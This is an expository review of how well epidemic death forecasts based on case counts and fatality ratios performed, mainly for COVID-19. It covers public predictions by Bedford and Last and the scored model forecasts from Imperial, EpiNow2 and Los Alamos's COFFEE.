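Splitting by age improved predictions of deaths only slightly overall. Robert and colleagues think it helped because the ages of reported cases shift when authorities start or stop looking for mild infections, and a single CFR doesn't account for that shift.

### Ebola, cholera and other diseases

No one appears to have published scores for Ebola forecasts that convert case counts into deaths with a fatality ratio and a delay. The most similar forecasts use transmission models, which predict infections and deaths together.

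During the West African Ebola epidemic, Shaman, Yang and Kandula fitted such a model to weekly cases, deaths and fatality ratios and ran it six weeks ahead (*Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, 2014). Forecasts that assumed no change in control measures were more accurate for Guinea and Sierra Leone than for Liberia, where growth was probably slowing and the forecasts overestimated both cases and deaths. An error in predicted infections would produce both overestimates, so the comparison mainly tested the transmission forecast.

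*Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* (Siettos, Anastassopoulou and colleagues, 2015) projected from data up to 21 December 2014 that deaths in Sierra Leone might exceed 5,000 by early March. WHO had counted 3,067 there by 12 January. With four more weeks of data, the paper estimated that each patient was infecting about 0.8 others, which meant the epidemic was shrinking.

Ebola is also a poor candidate for the method. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* reports that patients who died did so about two days after WHO was notified of the case. A forecast further ahead than that depends almost entirely on future cases. The death counts were also unreliable, because health workers lost track of many patients. *Assessing the Direct Effects of the Ebola Outbreak on Life Expectancy* therefore estimates deaths by multiplying reported cases by a fatality ratio and a correction for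 missed cases. This estimate can't be tested against the reported deaths, because it is meant to replace them.

*Transmission dynamics of cholera in Yemen, 2017* reports that the ratio of weekly deaths to weekly cases fell from 1.98% in mid-April to 0.27% in late June. Applying the April ratio to late June's cases would have predicted about seven times as many deaths as were recorded. The study assumes that the ratio fell because detection of cases improved, and it uses the ratio to correct the early case counts. This reverses the usual method, since it treats deaths as the more reliable series.

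The SARS and 2009 influenza analyses described earlier estimated the CFR and did not score forecasts of deaths.

### What hindcasts cannot show

Hindcasts usually rely on data that were corrected after the forecast date. Hierro and colleagues made their first estimates on 2 April 2020, but their published table uses data downloaded in October. If the initial count of the latest cases is 20% too low, a fixed-lag forecast made from it will also be 20% too low, and a hindcast on the completed data will not show this error. In Yemen, the first report for the latest week was always too low. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* describes a similar problem in Sierra Leone, where slow updates to the Ebola patient database made the counts for recent weeks too low.

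A hindcast that only cuts off later dates may still use figures that were corrected after the forecast date. An archive of past figures avoids this problem. Krymova and colleagues tested their case forecasts for 80 countries using only the data available on each forecast date, and compared the forecasts with the figures published on 10 January 2022.

Even with archived data, researchers can choose a rule after seeing the outcome. If they try ten lags and keep the one with the smallest error, the result will be partly luck. The same applies to choosing the country, the wave or the first forecast date, and readers can't tell how many versions failed. Researchers can rule out this kind of selection only by fixing their forecasts before the outcome is known.

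A test on one wave also can't show whether the rule will work in the next. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* found this problem in models that predict death from patients' characteristics rather than from case counts. A Dutch model fitted to patients from March 2020 predicted 17.1% mortality in the second wave, which was 7.1 percentage points too high. Fitting the model to the whole first wave reduced the error to 2.3 points, and correcting for the unusually high mortality in March reduced it to 0.5. Similar changes helped less in New York, where a March model was also 7.1 points too high. Using the whole first wave left the error at 7.2 points, and allowing for a change over time reduced it to 5.2.

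## Public predictions checked against later counts

The best-documented public prediction of deaths dates from November 2020, when US cases were rising fast and many people doubted that deaths would rise too.

### Bedford's forecast of 2,000 deaths a day

Trevor Bedford, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, made the forecast on Twitter. His dated index of posts, *#COVID19 pandemic* (2022), lists the first calculation under 10 November. He made it to answer people who had replied to his warning about cases with "but deaths aren't going up".

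The Atlantic's *How Many Americans Are About to Die* (2020), by Alexis Madrigal and Whet Moser, describes Trevor Bedford's method for forecasting deaths from case counts. Bedford compared seven-day averages of cases and deaths in state data and found that they correlated most strongly when deaths lagged cases by 22 days. Since August, deaths had averaged 1.8% of the cases reported 22 days earlier. He concluded that the country would report over 2,000 deaths a day in three weeks, even if cases stopped rising. The average on 10 November was 1,086 deaths a day.

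Bedford's method predicted far more deaths than most modelling groups expected. For the week ending 5 December, it gave more than 14,000 deaths, while the ensemble forecast the CDC published gave 8,606, with 13,416 as the upper end of its 95% interval.

States reported 14,969 deaths that week, according to the daily series that CDC archived in January 2021. The ensemble's central forecast was 43% too low, and the count was above the forecast's upper limit. States reported more than 2,000 deaths on each day from 1 to 5 December. The seven-day average passed 2,000 on 5 December and stayed above it until at least 20 January, when the archived series ends. An earlier copy that CDC archived on 12 December has the same daily counts from 16 November onwards, so later revisions did not create this match.

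Thanksgiving, on 26 November, affected the comparison because states reported fewer deaths over the holiday and caught up afterwards. The seven-day average fell from 1,658 on 25 November to 1,441 on 28 November. At the 25 November rate, states would have reported about 1,500 more deaths in the week to 28 November. Moving those deaths back from the following week leaves about 13,450 for the week to 5 December, almost exactly the ensemble's upper limit. The ensemble's central forecast would still have been 36% too low, and a forecast of 14,000 would have been 4% too high.

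### Why a different lag gave nearly the same date

The Atlantic asked Ryan Tibshirani, a forecasting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, to check Bedford's work. He found that the best lag varied widely between states, with a median of 16 days, and he could not confidently settle on one number. The shorter lag lowered the estimated fatality ratio to about 1.4%, because cases had been higher 16 days before the deaths than 22 days before.

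These changes hardly affected when deaths would reach 2,000 a day. That many deaths would require about 111,000 cases a day at a fatality ratio of 1.8%, or about 143,000 at 1.4%. Cases were growing by roughly 4% a day in early November, so reaching the higher number would take about six more days, but the shorter lag cancelled that delay. Deaths would reach 2,000 a day on 1 December by Bedford's figures and on 30 November by Tibshirani's.

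The choice of lag hardly affects a forecast under steady growth if the fatality ratio is estimated using the same lag, as in Thomas and Marks's French forecast. The agreement between Bedford's and Tibshirani's forecasts was therefore weak evidence that either had the right lag and ratio. Both forecasts would have been wrong if testing had suddenly changed or states had stopped reporting deaths promptly.

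The Atlantic also reports Tibshirani's finding that a lagged-ratio model would have predicted national deaths since July better than the ensemble did. This was a hindcast, and the article gives no error figures, but the finding gives Bedford's method some support beyond the few weeks in which it became famous.

### The level of deaths

"Over 2,000" is an easy target, because forecasts of 2,050 and 2,900 would both count as correct. As a stricter test, the table compares each predicted number with CDC's seven-day average of deaths on the target date. The predictions come from applying both pairs of numbers to the average daily cases in Bedford's posts, which were about 157,000 on 18 November and 172,000 on 25 November.

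| Lag and ratio | Average cases | Predicted deaths a day | Reported deaths a day | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford, 22 days and 1.8% | 157,000 (18 November) | 2,826 (10 December) | 2,305 | +23% |
| Bedford, 22 days and 1.8% | 172,000 (25 November) | 3,096 (17 December) | 2,622 | +18% |
| Tibshirani, 16 days and 1.4% | 157,000 (18 November) | 2,198 (4 December) | 1,981 | +11% |
| Tibshirani, 16 days and 1.4% | 172,000 (25 November) | 2,408 (11 December) | 2,387 | +1% |

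Bedford was right about the threshold, but his ratio overestimated deaths by about a fifth. The source of the data makes little difference, since Bedford's own figure for average deaths on 9 December was 2,276 and CDC's was 2,319.

Thanksgiving doesn't explain the excess either. The average for 10 December covers 4 to 10 December, more than a week after the holiday, and any late reports would have raised that average. The holiday may explain part of Tibshirani's 11% error, because the average for 4 December includes the weekend after Thanksgiving.

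A better explanation is that cases slowed, growing by only 1.3% a day between 18 and 25 November. Suppose deaths stay at 1.4% of the cases 16 days earlier. They are then 1.8% of the cases 22 days earlier when cases grow by 4% a day, but only 1.5% when cases grow by 1.3% a day. Actual deaths on 10 and 17 December were 1.5% of the cases 22 days earlier. The ratio could therefore have fallen without any improvement in treatment or change in who was infected. This is the effect of the factor *A* described earlier.

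Bedford's 1.8% was also an average since August, and Madrigal and Moser found that 1.6% or 1.7% fitted recent data better. Their article opened with a minimum of 1.5%, which it multiplied by 150,000 cases a day to get 2,250 deaths a day. Daily cases averaged close to 150,000 around 16 November, and 22 days later daily deaths averaged 2,226, so the 1.5% ratio was almost exactly right.

Even the forecasts that were about 20% too high were much more accurate than assuming no change. Average deaths on 18 November were 1,296, so assuming they would stay at that level would have given a figure 44% too low for 10 December.

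*The Covid-19 Crystal Ball*, a blog post from mid-November 2020, applied Bedford's ratio to single days. It multiplied each day's cases from 4 to 15 November by 1.8% and assigned the resulting deaths to dates 23 days later (not 22), from 27 November to 8 December. It predicted a total of 28,965 deaths, 28% more than the 22,678 reported.

Predictions for individual days were much further off. The post predicted about 3,000 deaths for 6 December, based on the 170,792 cases of Friday 13 November. But 6 December was a Sunday, and states reported 1,118 deaths. The post warns that weekend reports are low and that the deaths from one day's cases will be spread over days or weeks, but its table doesn't adjust for either.

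### Last's three-week totals

The writer Jonathan Last used a version of the method that avoids the weekday problem. On 4 December 2020 he took the 3.4 million cases the country had recorded in the previous 21 days, multiplied them by 1.6%, a ratio he credited to Bedford, and predicted 54,000 deaths over the next 21 days. *70,000 More Americans Will Die Before Inauguration Day* (Goddard, 2020) quotes both this forecast and Last's later check, which found 52,584 deaths. CDC's series gives 52,634 for 4 to 24 December. By either count, the forecast was about 3% too high.

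A three-week total is easier to predict than the deaths on a given day, since weekend dips and short reporting delays mostly cancel out. It is still a useful test here because deaths were rising. A forecast that assumed deaths would stay at their 3 December average would have given a total of about 38,000, which is 28% too low.

Last then repeated the calculation with the 4.38 million cases from the latest 21 days and expected roughly 70,000 more deaths by 20 January 2021. Goddard published this forecast on 30 December. The CDC recorded 63,490 deaths from 31 December to 20 January, so the forecast was 10% too high. Including 30 December raises the count to 67,254 and lowers the error to 4%, but makes the period 22 days long.

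Christmas should have made the forecast too low, because offices closed over the holiday probably recorded fewer cases, which would reduce the prediction, and late reports of December deaths would increase the January count. But on 18 December, Texas reported 171,505 probable cases dating back as far as 1 November. If Last's total included all of them, they added about 2,700 deaths to his forecast.

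Last's second forecast was about as accurate as assuming that daily deaths would stay at their level before Christmas. The seven-day average of deaths was 2,682 on 23 December, just before the holiday disrupted reporting. Extending that number for 21 days would have given about 56,300 deaths, which is 11% too low. By 30 December, disrupted reporting had lowered the average to 2,283. A no-change forecast based on that figure would have been 24% too low, which would have made Last's method look much better by comparison.

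### The ratio falls in spring 2021

By 7 May 2021, when Bedford reviewed the method, he was using a ratio of 1.5% and a lag of 19 days, which matched both the winter rise in deaths and the fall after it. Applying these values to the case averages of 18 and 25 November gives forecasts that are 7% and 5% too high, much closer than his original forecasts. However, he chose the values after the winter wave, so their close fit is not a successful prediction.

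Bedford found that the ratio had stayed close to 1.5% from August 2020 to March 2021. From April the rule predicted too many deaths because the ratio fell below 1%. At a true ratio of 1%, a forecast based on 1.5% is 50% too high, and the error grows as the ratio falls. Bedford attributed the decline to vaccination, which had reached many of the older people most likely to die.

A forecaster who kept updating the ratio would have done better, but would still have overestimated deaths. Suppose the ratio fell steadily from 1.5% to 0.9% over six weeks. At the end, the latest deaths would reflect the ratio from 19 days earlier, about 1.17%. A forecast using this figure would be 30% too high, compared with 67% for one that still used 1.5%.

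The ratio stayed stable for eight months, which gave forecasters looking three weeks ahead many chances to use the method successfully. They could not tell from the record when the stability would end, but anyone following the vaccination campaign in early 2021 had good reason to expect a lower ratio.

### Predictions for Delta and Omicron

Public forecasts that multiplied cases by a fatality ratio and gave a date are harder to find for the Delta wave. Prominent predictions were about case numbers instead. In July 2021, the British epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said it was "almost certain" that the United Kingdom would reach 100,000 cases and 1,000 hospital admissions a day, according to the BBC's *Covid*. The country had just recorded more than 50,000 cases two days in a row.

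Cyprus Mail's *End in sight of pandemic in Britain, epidemiologist says* (2021) reported that, by 27 July, daily cases had fallen six days in a row. Ferguson had not forecast deaths from a ratio, so his miss is not evidence about whether such ratios were reliable. But multiplying his predicted 100,000 cases by even a perfectly accurate ratio would have given at least about twice as many deaths as occurred that summer. Forecasts based on cases already reported avoid this error but cover only the next few weeks.

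On 13 January 2022, the blog post *Omicron is still going to kill a lot of Americans* predicted that US deaths might reach 6,000 a day by mid-February. It applied the ratio of deaths to cases from South Africa, where Omicron had spread earlier, to American cases from early January. The seven-day average of US deaths peaked at around 2,500 a day in early February, so the forecast was more than double the actual peak.

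On 17 February, the author explained why the forecast had been too high. About a week after it was made, British data had suggested that Omicron was half as deadly as the South African counts implied. The author suspected that South Africa had missed many infections, which would make its fatality ratio too high for a country that detected more of them. Halving the forecast would have given 3,000 deaths a day, which was still too high but much closer to the actual count.

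The previous winter's rule would have done much worse. Bedford put the peak in average US cases at 806,000 a day on 14 January. Applying that rule's 1.5% ratio to this peak gives about 12,100 deaths a day on 2 February, nearly five times the actual level. A ratio of about 0.3% would have matched the actual deaths.

Forecasters also struggled to predict how deaths would relate to cases. Your Local Epidemiologist's *Omicron Update Dec 22* describes 16 scenarios for the United States. The most favourable had 190,000 cases and 1,400 deaths a day by mid-January, and the worst had more than 500,000 cases a day. Cases rose well past 500,000, but average daily deaths on 17 January were nearly 1,700, only about a fifth above the most favourable scenario. Deaths kept rising for about two more weeks, so the mid-January figure understates the wave's eventual toll. Even so, a forecaster who knew the case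 count in advance could easily have predicted far too many deaths.

Some predictions were too low. *The IHME Report* discusses a January 2022 forecast by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, that deaths would peak below 2,000 a day. The actual peak was at least a quarter higher.

Other predictions were too vague to test the method. PBS's *U.S. faces a wave of omicron deaths in coming weeks, models predict* reported that modellers expected between 50,000 and 300,000 more deaths by mid-March. Spread over eight weeks, that is about 900 to more than 5,000 deaths a day, or roughly half to three times the rate at the time. The range may have accurately reflected how little anyone knew about Omicron's fatality ratio, but it was too wide to be much use to hospitals or mortuaries for planning.

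### Which predictions people remember

These examples are not a random sample of public forecasts, because forecasters have good reason to mention a correct prediction of a disaster again. Bedford titled his post of 3 December 2020 "Mortality projections were accurate", and Last introduced his second forecast by reporting the success of his first. The blog table that was 28% too high received no comparable follow-up.

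If enough people make predictions, one can be very accurate by chance. Suppose 20 commentators each forecast a three-week total, and their errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% too low and 50% too high. The chance that at least one of them comes within 3% of the count is about 71%. Last based his number on a method and ratio he had stated in advance, so his success deserves more credit than a lucky guess. But a single error of 3% is poor evidence that the method is usually that accurate, and his next error was larger.

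The same selection can happen within a single article. The Atlantic discussed fatality ratios of 1.4%, 1.5%, 1.6%, 1.7% and 1.8%. A reader who remembers the 1.5% will think the forecast was nearly perfect, while one who remembers the 1.8% will think it was about a fifth too high. Axios' *Coronavirus deaths will likely soar* repeated the calculation with 1.5%, which later looked best, though its writer could not have known that at the time.

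News reports can also pick out the most alarming part of a range. At the end of December 2020, Political Wire's *U.S. Sets New Record for Daily Covid-19 Deaths* (2020) quoted a CNN report that more than 80,000 Americans could die over the next three weeks, according to the CDC's ensemble forecast. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) gave a range of 383,000 to 424,000 total deaths by 23 January. About 341,000 people had died by 30 December, so the range implied 42,000 to 83,000 more deaths, and CNN's figure was close to the top. Someone who checked only CNN's figure would conclude that the ensemble was much too high, although the count was on course to finish inside its range.

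The successful forecasts from the winter of 2020–21 also overlap. Bedford, Madrigal and Moser, and Last all relied on the same relation between cases and deaths in the same national wave, and both Last and the blog post took their ratio from Bedford. If that ratio had suddenly fallen in November, all of them would have been wrong. Their forecasts are better counted as one success, with different degrees of precision, than as several independent ones.

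The timing of these predictions probably also makes the method look more reliable than it is. The fixed-lag forecast does well while cases grow steadily and badly when the trend reverses. Bedford and Last published their forecasts while cases were rising, which is when people most want to know how many will die.

Two of the misses are known only because the forecasters reported them. Bedford showed where his rule had stopped working, and the Omicron forecaster added a correction at the top of the original prediction. Most people who make forecasts online have no obligation to report their errors, so the true share of misses is probably higher than these examples suggest.

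## Real-time forecasts by models that use case counts

Several research groups published death forecasts on a fixed weekly schedule, so their record includes failures as well as successes. Four of the groups that forecast deaths from reported cases were at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Southern California.

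### Imperial College's case-based model

From 8 March 2020, Imperial forecast the next week's daily deaths for every country where the virus was clearly spreading. Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, scored the forecasts made up to 29 November 2020 for 81 countries. Each forecast gave equal weight to three models. Two used only deaths and assumed the virus would keep spreading at its recent rate. The third, DeCa, also used cases.

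*Supplementary Information for Global predictions of short- to medium-term COVID-19 transmission trends* (2021), a methods supplement to an earlier version of the paper, describes a convolution forecast called DeCa. DeCa weights past cases by a gamma distribution of delays from case report to death (mean 10 days, standard deviation 2 days). For each day of the coming week, it then applies the latest convolutional ratio to the weighted cases and draws the number of deaths from a binomial distribution.

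About 95% of the assumed delays are between 6 and 14 days, so DeCa behaves much like a forecast with a fixed ten-day lag. For days with no case report yet, it draws a case count from a distribution with the same mean and spread as last week's daily cases, which assumes no growth. The supplement points out that this hardly affects the forecasts, because only about 2% of the assumed delays are a week or less. Real delays were probably more spread out. With the distribution Marschner estimated for Victoria, about 13% of deaths would come within a week of diagnosis.

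DeCa calculates the latest ratio from a single day's deaths. Imperial used data up to Sunday, and many countries reported fewer deaths at weekends. Unless the team smoothed the counts first, the ratio could have been too low for the whole following week.

### How accurate Imperial's combined forecasts were

The combined one-week forecasts had a mean relative error of 0.4. Imperial simulated thousands of possible outcomes for each forecast, and the measure averages over all of them:

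mean relative error = average of |reported deaths − simulated deaths| ÷ (reported deaths + 1)

The mean relative error reflects the spread of the simulations as well as the error of the central forecast. If a country reports 99 deaths, and half the simulations gave 80 and half gave 118, their average is exactly right, but the mean relative error is 19 ÷ 100, or 0.19. A value of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the central forecast was typically off by 40%.

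The error was about as large as the variation in reported deaths within a week, so much of it may have come from irregular reporting that no model could predict. Bhatia and colleagues left out 53 countries where reported deaths varied the most, which probably lowered the average error.

Imperial's regular one-week forecasts used DeCa's predicted deaths directly. Their 50% intervals contained 58.7% of outcomes, according to the paper's text, and their 95% intervals contained 89.4%, so the 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow. The abstract gives 56.3% for the 50% intervals one week ahead, but that figure is for the first week of Imperial's separate four-week forecasts, which used growth estimates from several past weeks.

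The four-week forecasts became unreliable towards the end. Their mean relative error rose from 0.4 in the first week to 2.6 in the fourth, with a standard deviation of 28.3, so a few errors were very large. In two thirds of cases, the fourth week's error was still smaller than the death count.

Bhatia and colleagues compared the one-week forecasts with two baselines. One assumed that deaths would stay at their average over the previous ten days, and the other extended a straight line fitted to the same days. In weeks when the epidemic was definitely growing or definitely shrinking, the combined forecast had a smaller error than the no-change baseline about three quarters of the time. But it had a larger error than that baseline in 69% of weeks when the epidemic was only likely to be growing, and in 75% of weeks when the trend was unclear.

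They write that the combined forecast outperformed a forecast of no change in most instances. The performance supplement to the earlier version, also titled *Supplementary Information for Global predictions of short- to medium-term COVID-19 transmission trends* (2021), suggests a less favourable result. It defines the phases slightly differently and gives the number of weeks in each, counting each country's weeks separately.

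| Phase | Weeks | Beat no change | Beat straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely growing | 542 | 61% | 70% |
| Likely growing | 301 | 32% | 75% |
| Definitely decreasing | 251 | 81% | 96% |
| Likely decreasing | 224 | 55% | 88% |
| No clear direction | 887 | 33% | 81% |
| All weeks | 2,205 | 47% | 80% |

The overall percentages are averages weighted by the number of weeks. By this measure, the combined forecast beat a forecast of no change slightly less than half the time. The percentages don't reflect how much better or worse it was each time, and a forecast that is slightly worse when deaths are stable but much better in a surge could still be more useful.

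Two studies compared Imperial's forecasts for Germany and Poland with those of other teams. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covered October to December 2020. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covered January to April 2021. The researchers registered their scoring rules before the first forecast, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

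Imperial's one-week-ahead forecasts of deaths had a lower weighted interval score (WIS) than a no-change baseline, by 26% in Germany and 13% in Poland in the autumn, and by 51% in Germany and 17% in Poland in early 2021. Its intervals were too narrow in the autumn, when the 95% intervals contained five of ten outcomes in Germany and seven of ten in Poland.

All these scores are for the combination of three models. The performance supplement has no separate score for DeCa, so Imperial's results don't show how much the case counts helped, even though they cover many countries. The team also tried giving more weight to models with smaller past errors, but this made no substantial difference, which suggests that DeCa was not consistently much better than the two models that did not use case counts.

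### The same team with and without case data

A more direct comparison comes from Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. They submitted forecasts to the German and Polish Forecast Hub, a platform that collected predictions from many teams in a common format. Two of their models came from the EpiNow2 software package:

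- The convolution model made a convolution forecast from reported cases, with the weekday weights and negative binomial distribution described earlier.
- The renewal model estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed that this number would stay constant. When it forecast deaths, it was fitted only to past deaths and knew nothing about reported cases.

They also collected forecasts from people, mostly researchers at their own institution, who drew their predictions in a web application without needing a model. They averaged these to get the crowd forecast. The benchmark was an ensemble that took the median prediction of the other teams' models, of which there were usually about five.

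The table shows each forecast's average WIS two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's. Values above 1 are worse than the ensemble.

| Forecast | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams | 1 | 1 |
| Convolution model | 1.22 | not applicable |
| Crowd | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Renewal model | 1.79 | 1.40 |

The convolution model's score for deaths was 32% lower than the renewal model's. This is good evidence that case counts contain useful information about deaths two weeks ahead, because the same team ran both models with the same software. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of case data, since the renewal model also extrapolated growth differently, and an unexpected drop in reported deaths in December probably made its forecasts worse.

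Teams submitted forecasts on Mondays for weeks ending on Saturdays, so the four horizons were 5, 12, 19 and 26 days. The ensemble had the best death forecasts at every horizon, and the crowd beat the renewal model at all four. The convolution model beat both the crowd and the renewal model at 5 and 12 days but fell behind the crowd at 19 and 26 days.

The convolution model probably lost its advantage because it relied increasingly on the renewal model's case forecasts. At two weeks ahead, those forecasts were already 40% worse than the ensemble's. The convolution model's ranges for deaths also widened rapidly at longer horizons, as uncertainty about future cases grew. Better case forecasts might have kept it ahead of the crowd for longer, but the study didn't test this.

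The Hub's organisers left the convolution model out of the ensemble because they thought it was too similar to the renewal model. Bosse and colleagues later calculated that adding it would have lowered the median ensemble's error for deaths at every horizon, even though the model was less accurate than the ensemble. A less accurate model can help if its errors differ from the other models' errors. Adding the convolution model to a mean ensemble would have had mixed effects, mostly slightly negative.

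These comparisons of death forecasts cover only about 12 weekly forecast dates in two countries, from mid-December 2020 to the start of March 2021. That period includes Christmas, when cases and deaths were reported irregularly. With so few dates, the difference between 1.22 and 1.79 is more convincing than the difference between 1.22 and 1.26.

### Why people did better with cases than with deaths

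The crowd forecasters predicted cases better partly because they avoided very large errors. German cases stopped rising in November 2020, and every forecast initially overshot. The crowd adapted fastest, possibly because its members knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules introduced on 11 November. The renewal model extrapolated the recent exponential growth.

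News of this kind is less useful for predicting deaths two weeks ahead, because those deaths depend largely on cases already confirmed. The application showed people recent cases, deaths and tests, but they had to judge by eye how these were related. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to develop an intuition for this. The crowd consistently predicted too many deaths and mostly gave the narrowest ranges, and the WIS heavily penalises a narrow range when the outcome falls far outside it.

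This explanation is plausible, but the gap between 0.89 and 1.26 overstates the evidence for it. The crowd's score for deaths was only about 3% worse than the convolution model's, and that model did calculate the ratio and the delay. Both scored much worse than the ensemble, so much of the crowd's apparent weakness is due to how well the ensemble forecast deaths.

The scores also start at different times, in October for cases and December for deaths, but Bosse and colleagues found broadly similar results when they scored both from December. A typical crowd forecast combined just six people's predictions, and the only two people who took part every week had helped write the study.

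### Los Alamos's COFFEE model

COFFEE, the Los Alamos model, handles the delay more simply. Castro, Fairchild and colleagues (2021), in *COFFEE*, give this rule for deaths:

deaths on day *t* = CFR on day *t* × average daily cases over the ν days ending on day *t*

Here ν is the length of the averaging window, for example 7 or 28 days. The rule is equivalent to a convolution in which every delay from 0 to ν − 1 days is equally likely, so a 28-day window implies an average delay of 13.5 days. This distribution is unrealistic, but as with a wrong lag, the errors largely cancel while cases grow or shrink steadily.

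COFFEE fits a trend to the CFR over four weeks, adjusting for the day of the week, and extends that trend into the future, whereas DeCa assumes that the latest CFR will continue. A floor and a ceiling stop the ratio from becoming implausibly low or high. Extending the trend can capture a further fall in the CFR when vaccination is lowering it steadily, but if the ratio has moved only because cases recently peaked, the model may extend a trend that is about to end.

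Each forecast includes a small hindcast to choose the window, floor and ceiling. The model fits the trend to four weeks of data and tests many combinations of the three settings on the following two weeks. It then refits the trend to the latest four weeks and simulates future deaths, most often using the combinations that did best in the test.

COFFEE also needs a case forecast because, for deaths 14 days ahead with a 28-day window, half of the days in the average are still in the future. The case model starts from the recent trend and gradually moves towards a constant number of cases. Castro and colleagues reason that people and governments act to slow the spread when cases rise, and relax when cases fall.

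Before these steps, COFFEE adjusts daily counts that at least three of five statistical tests identify as outliers. Such checks can matter for case-based forecasts. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its count. With a CFR of 2%, a model that treated them as new would place about 440 deaths later than they were due. Two Polish teams explicitly allowed for the late-reported cases in their forecasts, but the other teams did not.

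The document on COFFEE contains no scores, but both studies by Bracher and colleagues include it as LANL-GrowthRate. The table gives the average WIS for weekly deaths. It also includes the EpiNow2 renewal model, which used only deaths, and the median ensemble of all submitted models.

| Country and period | Weeks ahead | COFFEE | Renewal model | No change | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autumn 2020 | 1 | 128* | 120 | 263 | 135 |
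| Germany, autumn 2020 | 2 | 313* | 235 | 510 | 216 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 1 | 175* | 261 | 275 | 148 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 2 | 251* | 781 | 529 | 289 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 1 | 222 | 188 | 277 | 150 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 2 | 265 | 417 | 525 | 225 |
| Poland, early 2021 | 1 | 137 | 119 | 167 | 103 |
| Poland, early 2021 | 2 | 216 | 228 | 275 | 137 |

The asterisks mark scores with missing weeks. About a third of COFFEE's autumn forecasts are missing, and for each of those weeks Bracher and colleagues gave it the worst score that any other model received. COFFEE was therefore probably more accurate in the autumn than the table shows.

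COFFEE beat a forecast of no change in all eight comparisons, by 18% to 53%, but beat the ensemble in only two. The renewal model did better than COFFEE in three of the four comparisons one week ahead, but worse in three of the four two weeks ahead. In Germany in early 2021, moving from one to two weeks ahead raised COFFEE's score by 19% and more than doubled the renewal model's. This fits the idea that recent deaths predict next week's deaths well, and that cases become more useful a little further ahead. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody ran COFFEE without its case data.

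The University of Southern California's SIkJα model, which predicts deaths from a weighted sum of recent weekly cases, performed similarly. In early 2021, its WIS for deaths two weeks ahead was lower than that of a no-change forecast, by 34% in Germany and 39% in Poland. Its results were less consistent in autumn 2020, when it mostly gave single numbers. Its average error one week ahead was 206 deaths in Poland, compared with 437 for the no-change forecast, but in Germany it was 489, compared with 479 for the no-change forecast.

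### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

In both countries in early 2021, SIkJα's two-week-ahead case forecasts were slightly worse than a forecast of no change, but its death forecasts were much better. COFFEE's one-week-ahead forecasts for Germany were also worse than the baseline's for cases (WIS 33% higher) and better for deaths (WIS 20% lower).

The ensemble also forecast deaths better than cases, relative to a baseline that predicts no change. The table shows the ensemble's average WIS two weeks ahead divided by the baseline's.

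| Country and period | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, autumn 2020 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Poland, early 2021 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The difference was larger at longer horizons. Over both periods combined, the ensemble's case forecasts three and four weeks ahead were no better than a forecast of no change. Its 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained only 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. For deaths, the ensemble was still clearly better than a forecast of no change at four weeks, and its intervals contained about the expected number of outcomes.

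Bracher and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to forecast an epidemic. One is to project how the virus will spread, which requires assumptions about behaviour, government measures and variants. The other is to use a leading indicator, a series that changes before the one being forecast. Cases and hospital admissions are leading indicators for deaths, but the teams had no comparable indicator for cases. Other researchers had found only modest benefits from data such as mobility and web searches.

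But part of the contrast comes from the baseline, which forecasts no change. German cases were level for about half of the autumn study, as that baseline predicts. German deaths rose fairly steadily in the autumn and fell for most of the early 2021 study, so for deaths that baseline was easy to beat. In autumn 2020, extending the latest weekly growth in German deaths did as well as the ensemble one week ahead.

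The two studies also can't show how much of the ensemble's success with deaths came from case data. Its members included simulations of individual people, models of infection and recovery, and forecasts based on human judgement or statistical trends, and some also used hospital data. The studies covered 10 and 12 weeks of forecasts in two neighbouring countries, before many people had been vaccinated. A forecaster couldn't assume the same accuracy during a later wave when the CFR was changing quickly.

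### Changes of trend

A leading indicator should be most useful when a trend is about to change, and turning points in deaths were easier to predict than turning points in cases. When German cases began to rise again in late February 2021, as the Alpha variant replaced the original virus, most models responded only after the rise appeared in the counts. For deaths in Poland, the ensemble predicted the December 2020 peak quite well, while the crowd and the renewal model missed it. On 22 February 2021, the ensemble also predicted that Polish deaths would start to rise, which they did in early March. The rise lasted longer than predicted, but the later counts stayed within the ensemble's 95% intervals.

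Models can predict a turn in deaths but get its date wrong. In early January 2021, all the models in the study by Bosse and colleagues predicted that German deaths would fall two to three weeks before they did. Authorities had probably missed some cases over Christmas, which would make a case-based forecast too low. When deaths rose instead, the crowd and the renewal model overcorrected and predicted too many deaths in the following weeks. The ensemble and, to a slightly lesser degree, the convolution model captured the fall when it came at the end of January. In late March, the ensemble predicted that German deaths would start rising earlier than they did and keep rising for longer.

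These examples are too few to rank the models by how well they predict turning points. Bracher and colleagues warn that judging forecasts only at turning points favours models that often predict change. One German model was the only one to predict the rise in cases on 15 February 2021, but it had also predicted turning points earlier in the same decline.

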